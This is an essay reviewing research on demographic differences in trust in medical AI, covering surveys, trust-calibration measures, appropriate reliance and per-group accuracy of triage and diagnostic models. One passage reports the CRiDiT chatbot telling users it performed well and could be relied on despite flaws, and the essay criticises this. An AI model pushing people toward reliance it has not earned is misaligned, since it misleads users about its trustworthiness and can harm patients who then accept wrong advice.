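A survey led by Oliver Haimson at the University of Michigan asked a nationally representative sample of 742 people how they thought AI affected their lives and work. Nonbinary and transgender participants were the most negative, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence* (2025). Disabled people were also more negative than their peers, particularly those who were neurodivergent or had mental health conditions. Women were less positive than men, but Black participants were more positive than white participants.

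The university's announcement suggests that the negative views may stem from real harms, such as facial recognition software that misclassifies transgender people and health care models designed without disabled people in mind. That is plausible, but the announcement also cites racially biased predictive policing that leads to unjust arrests, and Black participants were still more positive than white ones. A group's history of harm does not by itself predict what its members will say about AI in general.

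The Pew Research Center found almost no difference between Black and white Americans when it surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026. Pasquini (2026), in the survey's *Appendix*, breaks down by race how comfortable people were with the idea of their own doctor using AI to diagnose and treat them:

| Group | Comfortable | Uncomfortable | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 39% | 54% | 7% |
| White | 31% | 59% | 9% |
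| Black | 30% | 57% | 13% |
| Hispanic | 24% | 64% | 11% |

Pew interviewed Asian adults only in English, so the first row leaves out many immigrants. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a similar pattern for decisions on health insurance claims. About 65% of Asian adults were open to AI playing a part, compared with 45% of Hispanic, 40% of white and 39% of Black adults.

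Since 2022, the share who expect AI to worsen patients' health has risen by 12 points among Black adults and 11 points among Hispanic adults. It rose even more among adults under 30, from 29% to 45%, so racial discrimination in medicine can't fully explain the increase. Opinions also differ by income. Only a quarter of lower-income adults expected AI to improve patients' health, compared with 55% of upper-income adults.

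Other surveys have found Black respondents more wary. *Physician versus patient use of AI for diabetes prevention* found them less comfortable with physicians using AI. *What are the perceptions and concerns of people living with diabetes*, a British study of AI in screening for diabetic eye disease, found Black and Asian people less positive than white people. It notes that Asian respondents in an American study reported less distrust than others, and suggests that differences in health systems and inequality may explain the contrast.

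| Source | What people were judging | Black respondents compared with white respondents |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan School of Information | AI's effect on their lives and work | More positive |
| Nong and Platt | Their health system's responsible use of AI | No clear difference after adjustment |
| Nong and Platt | Their health system's protection from AI harm | Somewhat more trusting after adjustment |
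| Pasquini | Their own doctor's use of AI | About the same |
| *What are the perceptions and concerns of people living with diabetes* | AI in eye screening (UK) | Less positive |

Nong and Platt's two results come from comparing Black and white respondents who had similar general trust and similar experience of discrimination. Black patients as a whole could still be less trusting than white patients if more of them have faced discrimination. Race is at best a rough indicator of whether someone has been harmed, so researchers who want to know how harm affects trust in AI should ask respondents about the harm, as Nong and Platt did.

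### What patients want to know before they choose

Pollsters seldom tell respondents how well an AI system works. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, gave 3,000 US adults that information and varied it at random. Participants imagined taking a rash to a clinic where AI would make an initial diagnosis from a photograph. They chose one visit from each of six pairs and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis.

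| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
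| Training data representative of the US population | No information about the data | +11.9 |
| Approved by the US drug and device regulator | Not approved | +11.1 |
| Certified by the Mayo Clinic, a leading hospital | Not certified | +11.1 |
| Certified by the local hospital | Not certified | +7.8 |

The trust ratings followed much the same pattern. Participants therefore responded most to how well the system performed, which was the fact that mattered most. This resembles Jacovi and colleagues' causal test, in which warranted trust changes when the model gets better or worse. But Bracic and colleagues changed only the description of the system, and participants had no reason to think it false. A Group B patient would hear about the triage tool's accuracy from the hospital, if at all. The researchers say that patients rarely receive such information.

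Certification by the local hospital did the least to attract people. They may have thought the Mayo Clinic more expert, or seen that a hospital has an interest in approving its own equipment. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but either way, a hospital trying to win over Group B would do better with an outside certificate.

Surprisingly, participants were no less likely to choose a system whose training data were disproportionately white, male and wealthy than one about which they had no information. Some may have assumed that undisclosed data would be just as skewed. Or opposite reactions may have canceled out in the average. About 62% of participants were white, so if the disclosure made them 5 points more likely to choose a visit and everyone else 8 points less likely, the average effect would be about zero. The sample included 382 Black and 504 Hispanic adults, but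 the main results compare only men and women, so they don't rule this out.

### Whether people who mistrust doctors prefer algorithms

One might expect people whom doctors have treated badly to welcome AI. Lee and Rich (2021) tested this idea in an early experiment, *Who Is Included in Human Perceptions of AI?*, with 187 Americans recruited online, 45% of them Black and the rest white. Participants completed the Group-Based Medical Mistrust Scale. A week later, they read about a skin cancer screening carried out by either an AI system or a physician, then rated their trust in the decision from 1 to 7. Lee and Rich split the participants into two groups at the median mistrust score.

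| Participants | Trust in the physician | Trust in the AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low medical mistrust | 5.78 | 4.98 | 0.80 |
| High medical mistrust | 5.01 | 4.66 | 0.35 |

People with low mistrust trusted the physician significantly more than the AI. Among people with high mistrust, the difference was not statistically significant, and Lee and Rich concluded that this group trusted the two equally.

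That conclusion is too strong. The high-mistrust half had only about 90 people, so the study could have missed a real difference there. The published standard errors imply that the true difference in that half could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9, and that the contrast between the two halves, 0.80 against 0.35, could easily be due to chance.

On average, high-mistrust participants rated the physician 0.77 lower than low-mistrust participants did, and the AI 0.32 lower. If this pattern is real, the difference between the physician's and the AI's ratings is smaller among high-mistrust participants because they rated the physician lower, not because they rated the AI higher.

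Both averages are above 4, the middle of the scale, and so is the average of 4.6 for Black participants with high mistrust. These participants trusted the decisions less than other people did, but on balance they still trusted them. Later researchers have sometimes described the result more bleakly. For example, *Promise or Peril?* (Parker, Vardoulakis and Harrington, 2026) describes it as showing that Black participants who mistrusted medical staff found AI equally untrustworthy.

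The experiment was also run before millions of people had talked to a chatbot. Its AI was an unseen system that replaced the doctor and returned a verdict within a week, so the experiment provides little evidence of how a mistrustful patient would react to a system she could question directly.

### Reasons people give

Interviews can show what people have in mind when they answer a survey, but not how common an opinion is. For *Designing with Medical Mistrust*, Baseman, Huda and Arriaga (2026) interviewed 16 residents of two publicly subsidised apartment buildings in a southern US city. All but one were Black, and most had type 2 diabetes.

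Many of them worried that money influenced medical care. Some thought that doctors ordered needless tests or overprescribed drugs for profit, and one believed that drug companies rewarded doctors with trips to Hawaii. When discussing an AI system for diabetes care, residents asked who would control it and why. One said, "Anything a computer does, a man told it to do." An accuracy score would not reassure someone with this concern, because a clinic could use the system to sell more treatment even if it identified every foot ulcer correctly.

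AI could also reduce trust in the doctor who uses it. Two residents asked why someone who had been to medical school would need a computer's help. But a resident who thought doctors meant well favoured health AI, provided nobody intended harm. Both reactions fit Nong and Platt's finding that trust in the health system strongly predicts trust in its AI.

Lee and Rich held follow-up interviews with 21 people, most of them with fairly high medical mistrust, and several had concerns about data. One woman wondered whether the patients in the AI's image collection had given their pictures voluntarily. Another feared that someone might leak or steal photographs of private parts of her body. These worries closely match the Havasupai's complaint about their blood samples.

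Other interviewees hoped that AI would protect them from biased care. Parker and colleagues, who work at Google, held workshops with 18 Black adults in the summer of 2024. Participants said AI could offer second opinions and so bring some fairness to an unjust health system, a use the researchers compare to armour. But they also thought bias in health AI was inevitable, and they disliked having to trust health care providers to use it fairly. Patients who consult AI themselves don't have to rely on providers in this way, although the AI's developers may still have built in bias.

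The workshop participants were more enthusiastic about AI than a national sample, but they were an unusual group. Google recruited them from people who had volunteered for its research, and people who distrust technology companies are unlikely to volunteer. Participants also had to be interested in racial equity in health and have either some familiarity with AI or some experience in health care.

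In Lee and Rich's study, six interviewees, three Black and three white, assumed that an AI could not be biased. Another six, all Black and with medium or high mistrust, raised the risk of bias unprompted. They wanted to know how accurate the system was on darker skin, and one recalled that older sensors had trouble detecting dark-skinned people. Lee and Rich showed them a general statement of fairness, which did not answer this specific, testable question. One participant said the statement made her worry more, because fairness had not occurred to her as a problem until she read it.

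*Where is this coming from?* (Balloli, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) reports on four focus groups about pregnancy care with 24 patients, clinicians and community health workers. Participants wanted to check an AI tool's claims for themselves, a view the paper summarises as the principle that trustworthiness "must be inspectable and not asserted". The groups disagreed about what makes information credible, but all of them wanted transparency and some recourse when a tool gets things wrong. A vetted answer meets that demand only if patients can find out who vetted it and how to challenge it.

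### Trust in the technology and in those who use it

People often admire AI but distrust the organisations that use it, and a single trust score can hide this. The clearest example is a small survey of 58 Black women, which Guillemet and Korpan (2025) describe in *Beyond the blank slate*, written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The researchers adapted the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale, which asks people how far they agree with statements about AI, and added questions from another scale about trauma passed down through generations.

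| Statement | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Are impressed by what AI can do | 94% |
| Think AI has many beneficial applications | 81% |
| Want to use AI in their jobs | 73% |
| Think AI is used to spy on people | 67% |
| Are anxious about its future use | 53% |
| Support its use by law enforcement | 15% |
| Think organisations use it ethically | 6% |

Most of the women liked the technology, but only 6% trusted the organisations deploying it, and a better model would do little to change that figure. An evaluator who averaged these answers might wrongly report that the women were lukewarm about AI.

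The percentages are unreliable. Guillemet and Korpan call the study preliminary, and it was unpublished when they described it. They found participants through community and personal networks and offered them entry to a raffle for a $20 gift card. Even a random sample of 58 would have a margin of error of about 13 points around the 53% who were anxious, and 6% of 58 is three or four women. Women who reported harm from institutions were far more likely to mistrust AI, and Guillemet and Korpan treat mistrust as a direct consequence of lived experience, but a correlation in a sample this small and unrepresentative cannot establish the cause.

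Larger surveys also suggest that views of AI depend on who is using it. KFF reports that Hispanic adults stand out for using AI to get health information, but in Pew's survey they were the group least comfortable with a doctor using it. Both findings may hold because a person who consults a chatbot decides what to tell it and can ignore the answer, while a patient may not know that their doctor is using AI.

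The wording of a question determines which of these attitudes it measures. Nong and Platt asked about the health care system's conduct, so their 65.8% is mainly evidence about trust in operators. Bracic and colleagues asked about trust in a diagnosis, which is closer to trust in a model. The hospital in the triage example should therefore ask Group B separate questions about the tool and the hospital itself, so that it can learn whether to examine its software or its own behaviour.

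### Missing and uncertain answers

How analysts treat unsure respondents can change the apparent differences between groups. In the Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, 86% of white adults and 64% of Black adults said a provider should tell patients when it uses AI to make a diagnosis. But 15% of Black adults were unsure, about twice the share of white adults. Among those who answered yes or no, the figures are 92% and 78%, so the gap shrinks from 22 points to 14.

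The remaining difference is still large, but answers to Pew's question don't show whether it reflects indifference or resignation. Some Black patients may expect disclosure to change little about how a doctor treats them, and a hospital could easily mistake that for minding less about undisclosed AI.

Answers to questions about control are similarly hard to interpret. Some 60% of white adults said they had little or no say over whether a provider used AI in their care, compared with 43% of Black adults. But only 16% of all respondents said a provider had ever used AI in their care, and 46% did not know, so many were estimating their influence over something they had never knowingly encountered. The gap therefore may not mean that Black patients have more control.

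Missing answers matter in smaller surveys too. Rinderknecht, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives of Black, Latinx, Indigenous, and Asian Communities on Health Data Use*, surveyed 230 adults and report that 76.4%, or 152 of the 199 who answered, understood how health care can use AI. If none of the other 31 understood it, the share would be 66%.

Survey scores leave out people who don't reply. Suppose only 30% of Group B's patients return the hospital's survey, and half of those say they trust the triage tool. If only one in five of the others trusts it, the true figure is 29% rather than 50%. Pollsters can weight their results so that Group B counts in proportion to its size, but this does not help if the members who reply differ from those who don't. Patients who expect the hospital to ignore or misuse their answers have good reason not to reply.

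The questions can also put people off. Baseman and colleagues planned to use the Medical Mistrust Index at both apartment buildings, but dropped it at one after a residents' representative objected that its language was insensitive. They avoided offending the people they wanted to hear from, but had no score for that building. If a hospital mailed out the same questionnaire and few people returned it, the hospital might never learn why.

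### Trust among people with few alternatives

A high trust score may partly reflect a lack of other options. *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, reports slightly higher trust among people without regular access to care. Uninsured people are also more likely to use AI for health information. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*, which draws on KFF's survey from early 2026, reports that 40% of uninsured adults had done so, compared with 31% of insured adults.

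The higher trust has several possible explanations. People who use AI more may have found it helpful. They may also have no doctor to tell them when it is wrong, so they would keep trusting it after errors that a patient with a doctor would discover. People also answer questions about trust with a comparison in mind. A woman with a good doctor may compare the chatbot with him, while a woman without one may compare it with guessing. Both might think it is right seven times out of ten, but only the second might say she trusts it.

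The difference NORC found is small, and people without access to care are not generally more favorable toward AI in medicine. Nong and Platt found no clear difference between insured and uninsured people in how much they trust health systems to use AI, although their estimate was imprecise. Pew found lower-income adults less open to AI than upper-income adults for all eight health care tasks it asked about. Lack of access may increase people's trust in a chatbot they can consult for free without increasing their trust in a hospital that uses AI on them.

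Having alternatives can increase trust as well. In Baseman and colleagues' interviews, residents who felt little medical mistrust emphasised that they could change doctors or refuse a recommendation. One said that knowing this made seeing a doctor less worrying. So two patients could give the triage tool the same high rating, one because she can ask for the nurse instead and the other because she has nowhere else to go. An evaluator could distinguish between them by asking whether they had a realistic alternative, and whether they would still choose the tool if they had one.

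### Whether a questionnaire works alike across groups

Researchers often combine several questions into one trust score and compare the averages of different groups. The comparison is fair only if the questions work in the same way for each group, a property that statisticians call measurement invariance. To test it, they usually assume that each answer depends on an underlying level of trust that nobody can observe directly:

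answer = *a* + *b* × trust + error.

If the scale sets average trust at 0, *a* is the typical answer of someone with average trust, and *b* is how much the answer rises when trust rises by one unit. The error covers everything else that affects the answer. Each question has its own *a* and *b*, and the test checks in three steps whether they are the same in both groups:

- Configural invariance means that the same questions belong together in each group.
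- Metric invariance means that each question also has the same *b* in each group, so that an increase in trust has the same effect on the answers.
- Scalar invariance means that each question has the same *a* as well, so that people with equal trust give the same answers on average.

At each step, the researcher forces more of these numbers to be equal across groups and checks whether the model fits the data noticeably worse. Comparing group averages requires scalar invariance.

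Suppose the hospital measures trust in its triage tool with three questions, each scored from 1 to 5. Groups A and B have the same underlying trust in the tool, but Group B has learned to doubt the hospital. Their average answers might be as follows.

| Statement | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| The tool ranks patients accurately | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| The tool notices serious symptoms | 3.5 | 3.5 |
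| The hospital will use the tool responsibly | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Average score | 3.5 | 3.1 |

Group B trusts the tool no less than Group A does, even though its overall score is lower. The scale fails the scalar test because the third statement has a lower *a* in Group B. It might fail the metric test too. Suppose *b* is 0.8 for every statement in both groups, except the third statement in Group B, where it is 0.2 because answers depend mostly on the hospital's record. If an improvement in the tool raised everyone's underlying trust by one unit, Group A's score would rise by 0.8 and Group B's by 0.6. The hospital might wrongly conclude that Group B had been slower to recognise the improvement.

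Researchers often report Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely people's answers to different questions agree. Lee and Rich's two trust questions had an alpha of 0.95, which is very high. But answers to two questions can agree closely within each group even if the groups understand the questions differently.

Most racial comparisons in surveys of AI and health care have had no such test because they use single questions, such as Nong and Platt's two outcomes and Pew's question about comfort. With only one question, researchers cannot separate a difference in trust from a difference in how people interpret the words. Guillemet and Korpan used a longer scale but modified it, so evidence about the original would not automatically apply. They also surveyed only 58 people, all Black women, which would be too few for a convincing test even with a comparison group. Anyone who compares trust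 scores by race should be able to cite a test of that questionnaire on those groups. Until then, whether AI trust scales work alike for Black and white Americans is best treated as an open question.

Even if the survey passed the test, researchers using the standard model could not tell whether Group B's members had marked every answer 0.4 lower because they trusted the tool less or because they were wary of official surveys. Passing the test also would not show whether either group's trust was warranted.

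A failed test can itself be useful. The usual remedy is to drop or adjust the question that works differently between groups, which in the example is the one about the hospital. The other two questions would give a fairer comparison of trust in the tool, and both groups would score 3.5. But dropping the hospital question would also remove the survey's only evidence of what Group B thinks of the hospital's conduct, so the hospital should leave that question out of the score and report the answers separately.

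## Measuring whether trust is warranted

Even a questionnaire that works the same way in both groups would measure only how much the hospital's patients trust the triage tool. To judge whether that trust is warranted, an evaluator needs something to compare it with. Researchers have proposed three kinds of comparison, which are relevant to different tests of warrant.

| Method | What the evaluator compares | Test it serves |
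|---|---|---|
| Manipulation protocol | Trust before and after a real change in the system | Causal |
| Gap measure | The level of trust and the system's estimated trustworthiness | Accuracy |
| Appropriate reliance | How often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice | Accuracy, applied to behaviour |

None of these methods serves the evidence test, which requires an attitude to fit what its holder has reason to believe. An evaluator could approximate that test by asking patients how often the hospital had kept its commitments to them, then calculating how much trust that record supports. For a patient who reports 4 kept commitments out of 10, the formula given earlier yields 42%. If she puts the chance that the hospital will keep the next one at 45%, her trust fits her evidence. The method is rough because people may forget the routine visits and remember the one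 that went badly.

### Changing the system and measuring trust again

Jacovi and colleagues turned their causal definition of warranted trust into a three-step protocol. The evaluator measures people's trust in a system, changes how trustworthy the system is, and measures their trust again. The evaluator can lower trustworthiness, for example by handicapping the model, or raise it, even by replacing the model with an oracle that is always right. How much people's trust changes indicates how much of it is warranted.

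Trust can change for other reasons, so the protocol needs comparison groups. Suppose researchers show volunteers a hospital's old cases, with the tool's ranking of each patient and what later happened to them. Halfway through, the researchers switch to a version of the tool that makes many more mistakes, and average trust falls from 70 to 58 on a 100-point scale. Other volunteers see the original version throughout, and their trust falls from 70 to 65, perhaps because any long series includes a few errors. The change in the tool then accounts for 7 of the 12 points. A third group could see the original rankings on a shabbier screen. If their trust also fell to 58, the researchers would have reason to suspect that people respond to appearance as much as to performance.

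Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust exists only where a person depends on the system and has something to lose, so asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. Many experiments don't meet this condition. Jacovi and colleagues looked at seven datasets that researchers use to study explanations of language models, and judged that only two or three involved enough effort and risk for the question of trust to be meaningful. Studies in which volunteers read about strangers' chest pains at home have the same problem, because the volunteers have little at stake.

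Real patients have plenty at stake, but a hospital can't secretly make its triage tool worse to see whether they notice. Testing an improvement is easier to defend. If a hospital group installs a better version at half of its emergency departments six months before the others, evaluators can compare how trust changes at the two sets of sites.

*CRiDiT*, which presents a system for tracking trust during a conversation with a chatbot, came close to carrying out the protocol. Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks while a hidden researcher introduced flaws into some of its answers. In 16 of 25 such cases, the participant's measured trust did not change. Trust rose slightly on average among people without financial training who did the financial tasks. By the causal test, much of this trust looks unwarranted. But people can respond only to flaws they notice, so if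 a hospital changed its tool and nobody's trust changed, the most likely explanation would be that nobody noticed the difference.

The protocol can also mislead if the researchers change the wrong thing. Suppose Group B's distrust is mainly about how the hospital handles complaints. A more accurate tool might leave that distrust unchanged, and the researchers would record it as unwarranted. Jacovi and colleagues insist that any study of trust should state the contract in question. Here the contract concerns complaints, so the researchers would change the complaints procedure at some sites, perhaps by having an outside body handle them, and measure trust in the procedure before and after.

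### The gap between trust and trustworthiness

People can respond to every change in a system and still trust it far too much or too little. *CRiDiT* measures this gap as trust minus estimated trustworthiness, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A negative gap means under-trust. The paper sets the tolerance at 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.08 for hiring.

The result depends heavily on the second number. Suppose the triage tool's advice is right for 90% of patients in Group A and 70% in Group B, and that Group A makes up four-fifths of the hospital's patients. The tool is then right 86% of the time overall. A Group B patient who thinks it is right 72% of the time has a gap of −0.14 against the overall figure, so the hospital would record her as under-trusting and try to correct her belief. Against the figure for her own group, her gap is only 0.02, which is within all three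 tolerances.

The chatbot study had a similar problem. The researchers set the chatbot's initial trustworthiness at 0.925, its underlying model's score on a general benchmark. Participants' initial trust ranged from 0.54 to about 0.75, so all 15 sessions opened in "under-trust". The system was programmed to respond with a message saying that it performed well in general and that people could rely on it. *CRiDiT* acknowledges that the system had itself imposed the under-trust it reported. A hospital that used a vendor's headline accuracy could make the same mistake with Group B, and telling them to rely on the system would be harder to forgive.

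The machine and human estimates use the same scale but are based on different things, so they aren't directly comparable. The machine estimate depended on how serious the hidden researcher judged each flaw to be. The human estimate gave about 85% of the weight to whether participants accepted an answer and the rest to their ratings. A gap shows that the two estimates disagree, but not which of them is wrong. The tolerances also didn't work as intended. The legal tasks had the strictest tolerance, but the system flagged a problem at only 64% of steps there, compared with 82% in the financial tasks, because the gaps in the legal sessions happened to be smaller.

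Evaluators also have to choose which measure of performance to subtract from trust. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 British adults each saw 15 cases in which an AI system looked for melanoma in pictures of skin, and rated their trust in each prediction. The researchers compared these ratings with several benchmarks, including the system's accuracy on the cases each person saw, its precision (how many of its melanoma warnings were right) and its recall (how many melanomas it caught). Average trust was 0.70, which matched the accuracy people had experienced but differed significantly from the other benchmarks. The researchers warn that even the match may be due to chance.

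They also found that the set of cases a participant saw explained about 31% of the variation in calibration but only 6% of the variation in trust itself. They take this as a sign that people noticed how well the system was doing. But part of the difference is arithmetic. Someone who answers 70 every time, without noticing how well the AI is doing, is perfectly calibrated on a set where the AI is right 70% of the time and 20 points off on a set where it is right half the time.

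Participants barely distinguished between trusting a prediction, finding it trustworthy and thinking it accurate; the three ratings correlated at 0.87 to 0.93. So a small gap may mean only that people guessed the accuracy well, whether or not they trust whoever runs the system.

Some researchers classify trust as too high or too low without measuring how trustworthy the system is. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, propose cut-offs for interpreting scores on a trust questionnaire, based on responses from people who had watched short videos about facial recognition for policing or payments. They treat moderate-to-high trust as healthy, complete trust as possible over-trust, and strong distrust as under-trust. They advise interpreting scores in context, and their warning about very high scores is a real improvement on simply wanting more trust. But somebody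 who strongly distrusts police software because it misidentifies people like her would fall into the under-trust range, however bad the software was.

### Counting right and wrong advice separately

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To measure it, an evaluator has to know which advice was right and count how often people accepted right advice and wrong advice. Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that people accept, and under-reliance is the share of right advice that they reject.

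In the triage example, the evaluator counts a ranking as right if it matches how urgently the patient turned out to need care. The two groups' acceptance rates of 80% and 50% might break down as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients for whom the advice is right | 90% | 70% |
| Right advice accepted | 82% | 62% |
| Wrong advice accepted (over-reliance) | 62% | 22% |
| Right advice rejected (under-reliance) | 18% | 38% |
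| All advice accepted | 80% | 50% |

The bottom row averages the two acceptance rates, weighted by how often the advice is right. For Group A it is 0.9 × 82% + 0.1 × 62%, or 80%, and for Group B it is 0.7 × 62% + 0.3 × 22%, or 50%.

Group B trusts the tool less but is better at telling its right advice from its wrong advice. Its patients are 40 percentage points more likely to accept right advice than wrong advice, compared with 20 points for Group A. Perhaps people whose pain staff have dismissed before are quicker to object to a low ranking that doesn't fit how ill they feel. Group B still rejects more than a third of the right advice, which is a loss if the tool would have had those patients seen sooner. The acceptance rate alone can't show any of this, because Group B would also reach 50% by accepting half of all advice regardless of quality, or by accepting 71% of the right advice and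 1% of the wrong.

Combining the two rates into one score loses the information again. The share of patients who either accept right advice or reject wrong advice is 77.6% in Group A and 66.8% in Group B. Group A scores higher because the tool gives it right advice more often, even though its patients are worse at spotting errors.

Researchers have not agreed on how to score appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 experiments and finds three approaches. Ten used the traditional approach, which considers only the advice and the final decision, as in the table above. Its weakness is that a person may have already reached the same decision before seeing the advice. Suppose a patient gets 100 correct recommendations and accepts 70, but would have made 60 of those choices anyway. The advice changed her mind in only 10 of the 40 cases in which she started out wrong.

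In another ten experiments, people therefore made a decision before seeing the advice, and researchers counted only the cases in which either the decision or the advice was right, but not both. "Relative AI reliance" is the share of a person's mistakes that she corrects after seeing right advice, which here is 10 out of 40, or 25%. "Relative self-reliance" is how often she keeps her decision when it is right and the advice is wrong. The remaining two experiments tested whether the technology's influence left people better or worse off than they would have been alone. A hospital could adapt the decision-first approach by asking patients, before telling them their ranking, how soon they think they need to be seen.

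Trust scores predict appropriate reliance poorly. The review attributes this partly to trust being a broad impression, whereas reliance involves a decision about each piece of advice. A single score also can't determine two separate rates, so Group B, despite its lower trust, could be better or worse than Group A at telling good advice from bad. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about a system helped people calibrate their confidence in its reliability but hardly affected their willingness to take its advice.

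More of the experiments measured over-reliance (13) than under-reliance (8). An evaluator concerned about communities that go without care would need to measure both.

### What a successful campaign would do to Group B

Suppose the hospital runs a campaign that raises Group B's acceptance to 80%, the same as Group A's. The campaign persuades about three in five of the patients who used to refuse, whether the advice was right or wrong for them. Group B now accepts 85% of right advice and 68.3% of wrong advice.

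| Share of all Group B patients who | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept right advice | 43.4% | 59.5% | +16.1 |
| Accept wrong advice | 6.6% | 20.5% | +13.9 |
| Accept any advice | 50% | 80% | +30 |

An acceptance target would count this as complete success. Whether it helps Group B depends on how the cost of accepting a wrong ranking compares with the benefit of accepting a right one, both relative to asking for the nurse. Call the benefit 1 and the cost *c*. For every 100 patients, the campaign changes Group B's welfare by

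16.1 − 13.9*c*,

which is positive only if *c* is less than about 1.16.

| Cost of a wrong acceptance, relative to the benefit of a right one | Net effect per 100 patients |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | +9.2 |
| 1 | +2.2 |
| 1.16 | About 0 |
| 3 | −25.6 |
| 9 | −109 |

With the error weight of 3 that the earlier discussion of stakes supposed for a Group A patient, the campaign does considerable harm. With the weight of 9 for a Group B patient whose complaints staff ignore, it does much more. The combined score treats both kinds of error as equally bad, so it would rise from 66.8% to 69% and make the campaign look like an improvement.

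The case for the campaign is strongest where a wrong ranking does little harm. If a nurse checks on everyone in the waiting room every ten minutes, the benefit of people accepting correct advice more often could easily outweigh the harm from wrong rankings. The hospital could also make the campaign safer by introducing those checks first.

Suppose the hospital instead spends the money on fixing the tool, so that its advice is right for 90% of Group B. If patients still accept 62% of right advice and 22% of wrong advice, 55.8% of them accept right advice and 2.2% accept wrong advice. Overall acceptance rises only to 58%, so a manager whose bonus depends on acceptance would still choose the campaign. But compared with the campaign, fixing the tool leads to 3.7 fewer acceptances of right advice and 18.3 fewer acceptances of wrong advice per 100 patients, which makes it the better choice unless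 accepting wrong advice does less than about a fifth as much harm as accepting right advice does good.

This comparison depends on patients spotting errors as easily after the repair as before it. If the repair removed only the obvious mistakes, Group B might accept a larger share of the wrong advice that remained.

### Measuring performance by group

All these calculations require the tool's performance for Group B specifically, and even separate accuracy figures for each group can mislead. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, trained models on emergency visits to a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019. The models used information available at triage, such as blood pressure and the patient's main complaint, to predict whether the hospital would admit the patient.

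| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Visits that ended in admission | 43.5% | 28.4% |
| Predictions that were right | 75.0% | 78.6% |
| Admitted patients whom the model identified | 64.7% | 53.5% |

The model was more accurate for Black patients than for white patients, but it missed 46.5% of the Black patients who were later admitted, compared with 35.3% of the white patients. It missed just over half of the Hispanic patients who were later admitted. Accuracy was higher for Black patients because the hospital admitted a smaller share of them, so a prediction of "not admitted" was more likely to be correct. A model that predicted "not admitted" for everyone would be right for 71.6% of Black patients and 56.5% of white patients, but it would identify nobody who needed a bed.

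Overall accuracy can stay the same even when a model's predictions change for different racial groups. Licoppe and colleagues trained one model with the patient's race as an input and one without. Both were right 76.8% of the time, but adding race lowered the average predicted chance of admission by 3.1% for Black patients and 5% for Hispanic patients, and raised it by 1.9% for white patients.

Another problem is that the study counts a prediction as right if it matches what the hospital's doctors decided. If they sent home Black patients who should have stayed, a model that did the same would be scored as correct. This is a concern because *Emergency Department Wait Times for Urgent Evaluation by Race, Ethnicity, and Language* cites studies in which staff gave patients with the same complaint different urgency scores depending on race, ethnicity or language, and misjudged urgency more often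 for Black patients. An auditor would do better to check predictions against what happened to patients afterwards, such as whether they returned to hospital within days.

Given those findings, a tool that is bad for Group B could still be better for the group than a nurse's triage. The result may even differ between hospitals. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* reports that AI models were more accurate than clinicians overall (81.7% versus 77.8%), but had no significant advantage outside the city or country where developers had built them. The hospital therefore has to test both its tool and its nurses on its own patients.

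How patients speak may matter as much as their race. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) took 1,000 medical exam questions and had an AI model retell each patient's story in three ways: one that sounded like a clinician, one that emphasized money and work, and one that drew on family, tradition and bodily metaphor. Twelve language models then answered the questions, with an average accuracy of 63.5% on the clinical version, 54.6% on the second and 53.1% on the third.

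In one case, the clinical version said that a man with dementia had no hallucinations. In the culturally framed version, he said, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." Most models diagnosed him correctly from the clinical version, but from the culturally framed one, most chose a form of dementia that typically causes visual hallucinations, as though he had reported seeing spirits.

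Singh and colleagues caution that their retellings do not depict real communities. The retold stories were also longer than the clinical ones and often contained extra details, so the manner of speaking may not explain the whole drop in accuracy. But the gap persisted when the researchers looked only at stories with few additions. The models were small, and the strongest current systems might do better. Telling the models to ignore how the patient spoke barely helped. Having each model first rewrite the story as a clinical summary halved the gap, which suggests that developers can fix part of the problem once someone has measured it.

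Few studies measure whether trust in AI is warranted for these communities. *AI Triage in Primary Care* notes that evaluations rarely account for dialect, limited English or patients who mix languages, though an early result suggests they should. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described the same headache, blurred vision and nausea to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages. The model recommended the emergency room in 30% of runs in English and Arabic and in none in Japanese or Hindi, although it rated the symptoms as about equally severe. Adding a sentence that placed the patient in the United States raised the rate by up to 76.7 percentage points, so the model had apparently been guessing where people lived from their language. Wong tested only one set of symptoms, but a Hindi-speaking patient in Chicago could miss a recommendation to go to the emergency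 room because the model wrongly assumes they live abroad.

Checking a tool's performance by group can also show that the risk of bias is low. *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models* examined models that screen for a heart disease that is more common, and often missed, in Black Americans, and found a low risk of harm from bias. A result like that would give Black patients a good reason to trust the models, which an overall accuracy figure could not.

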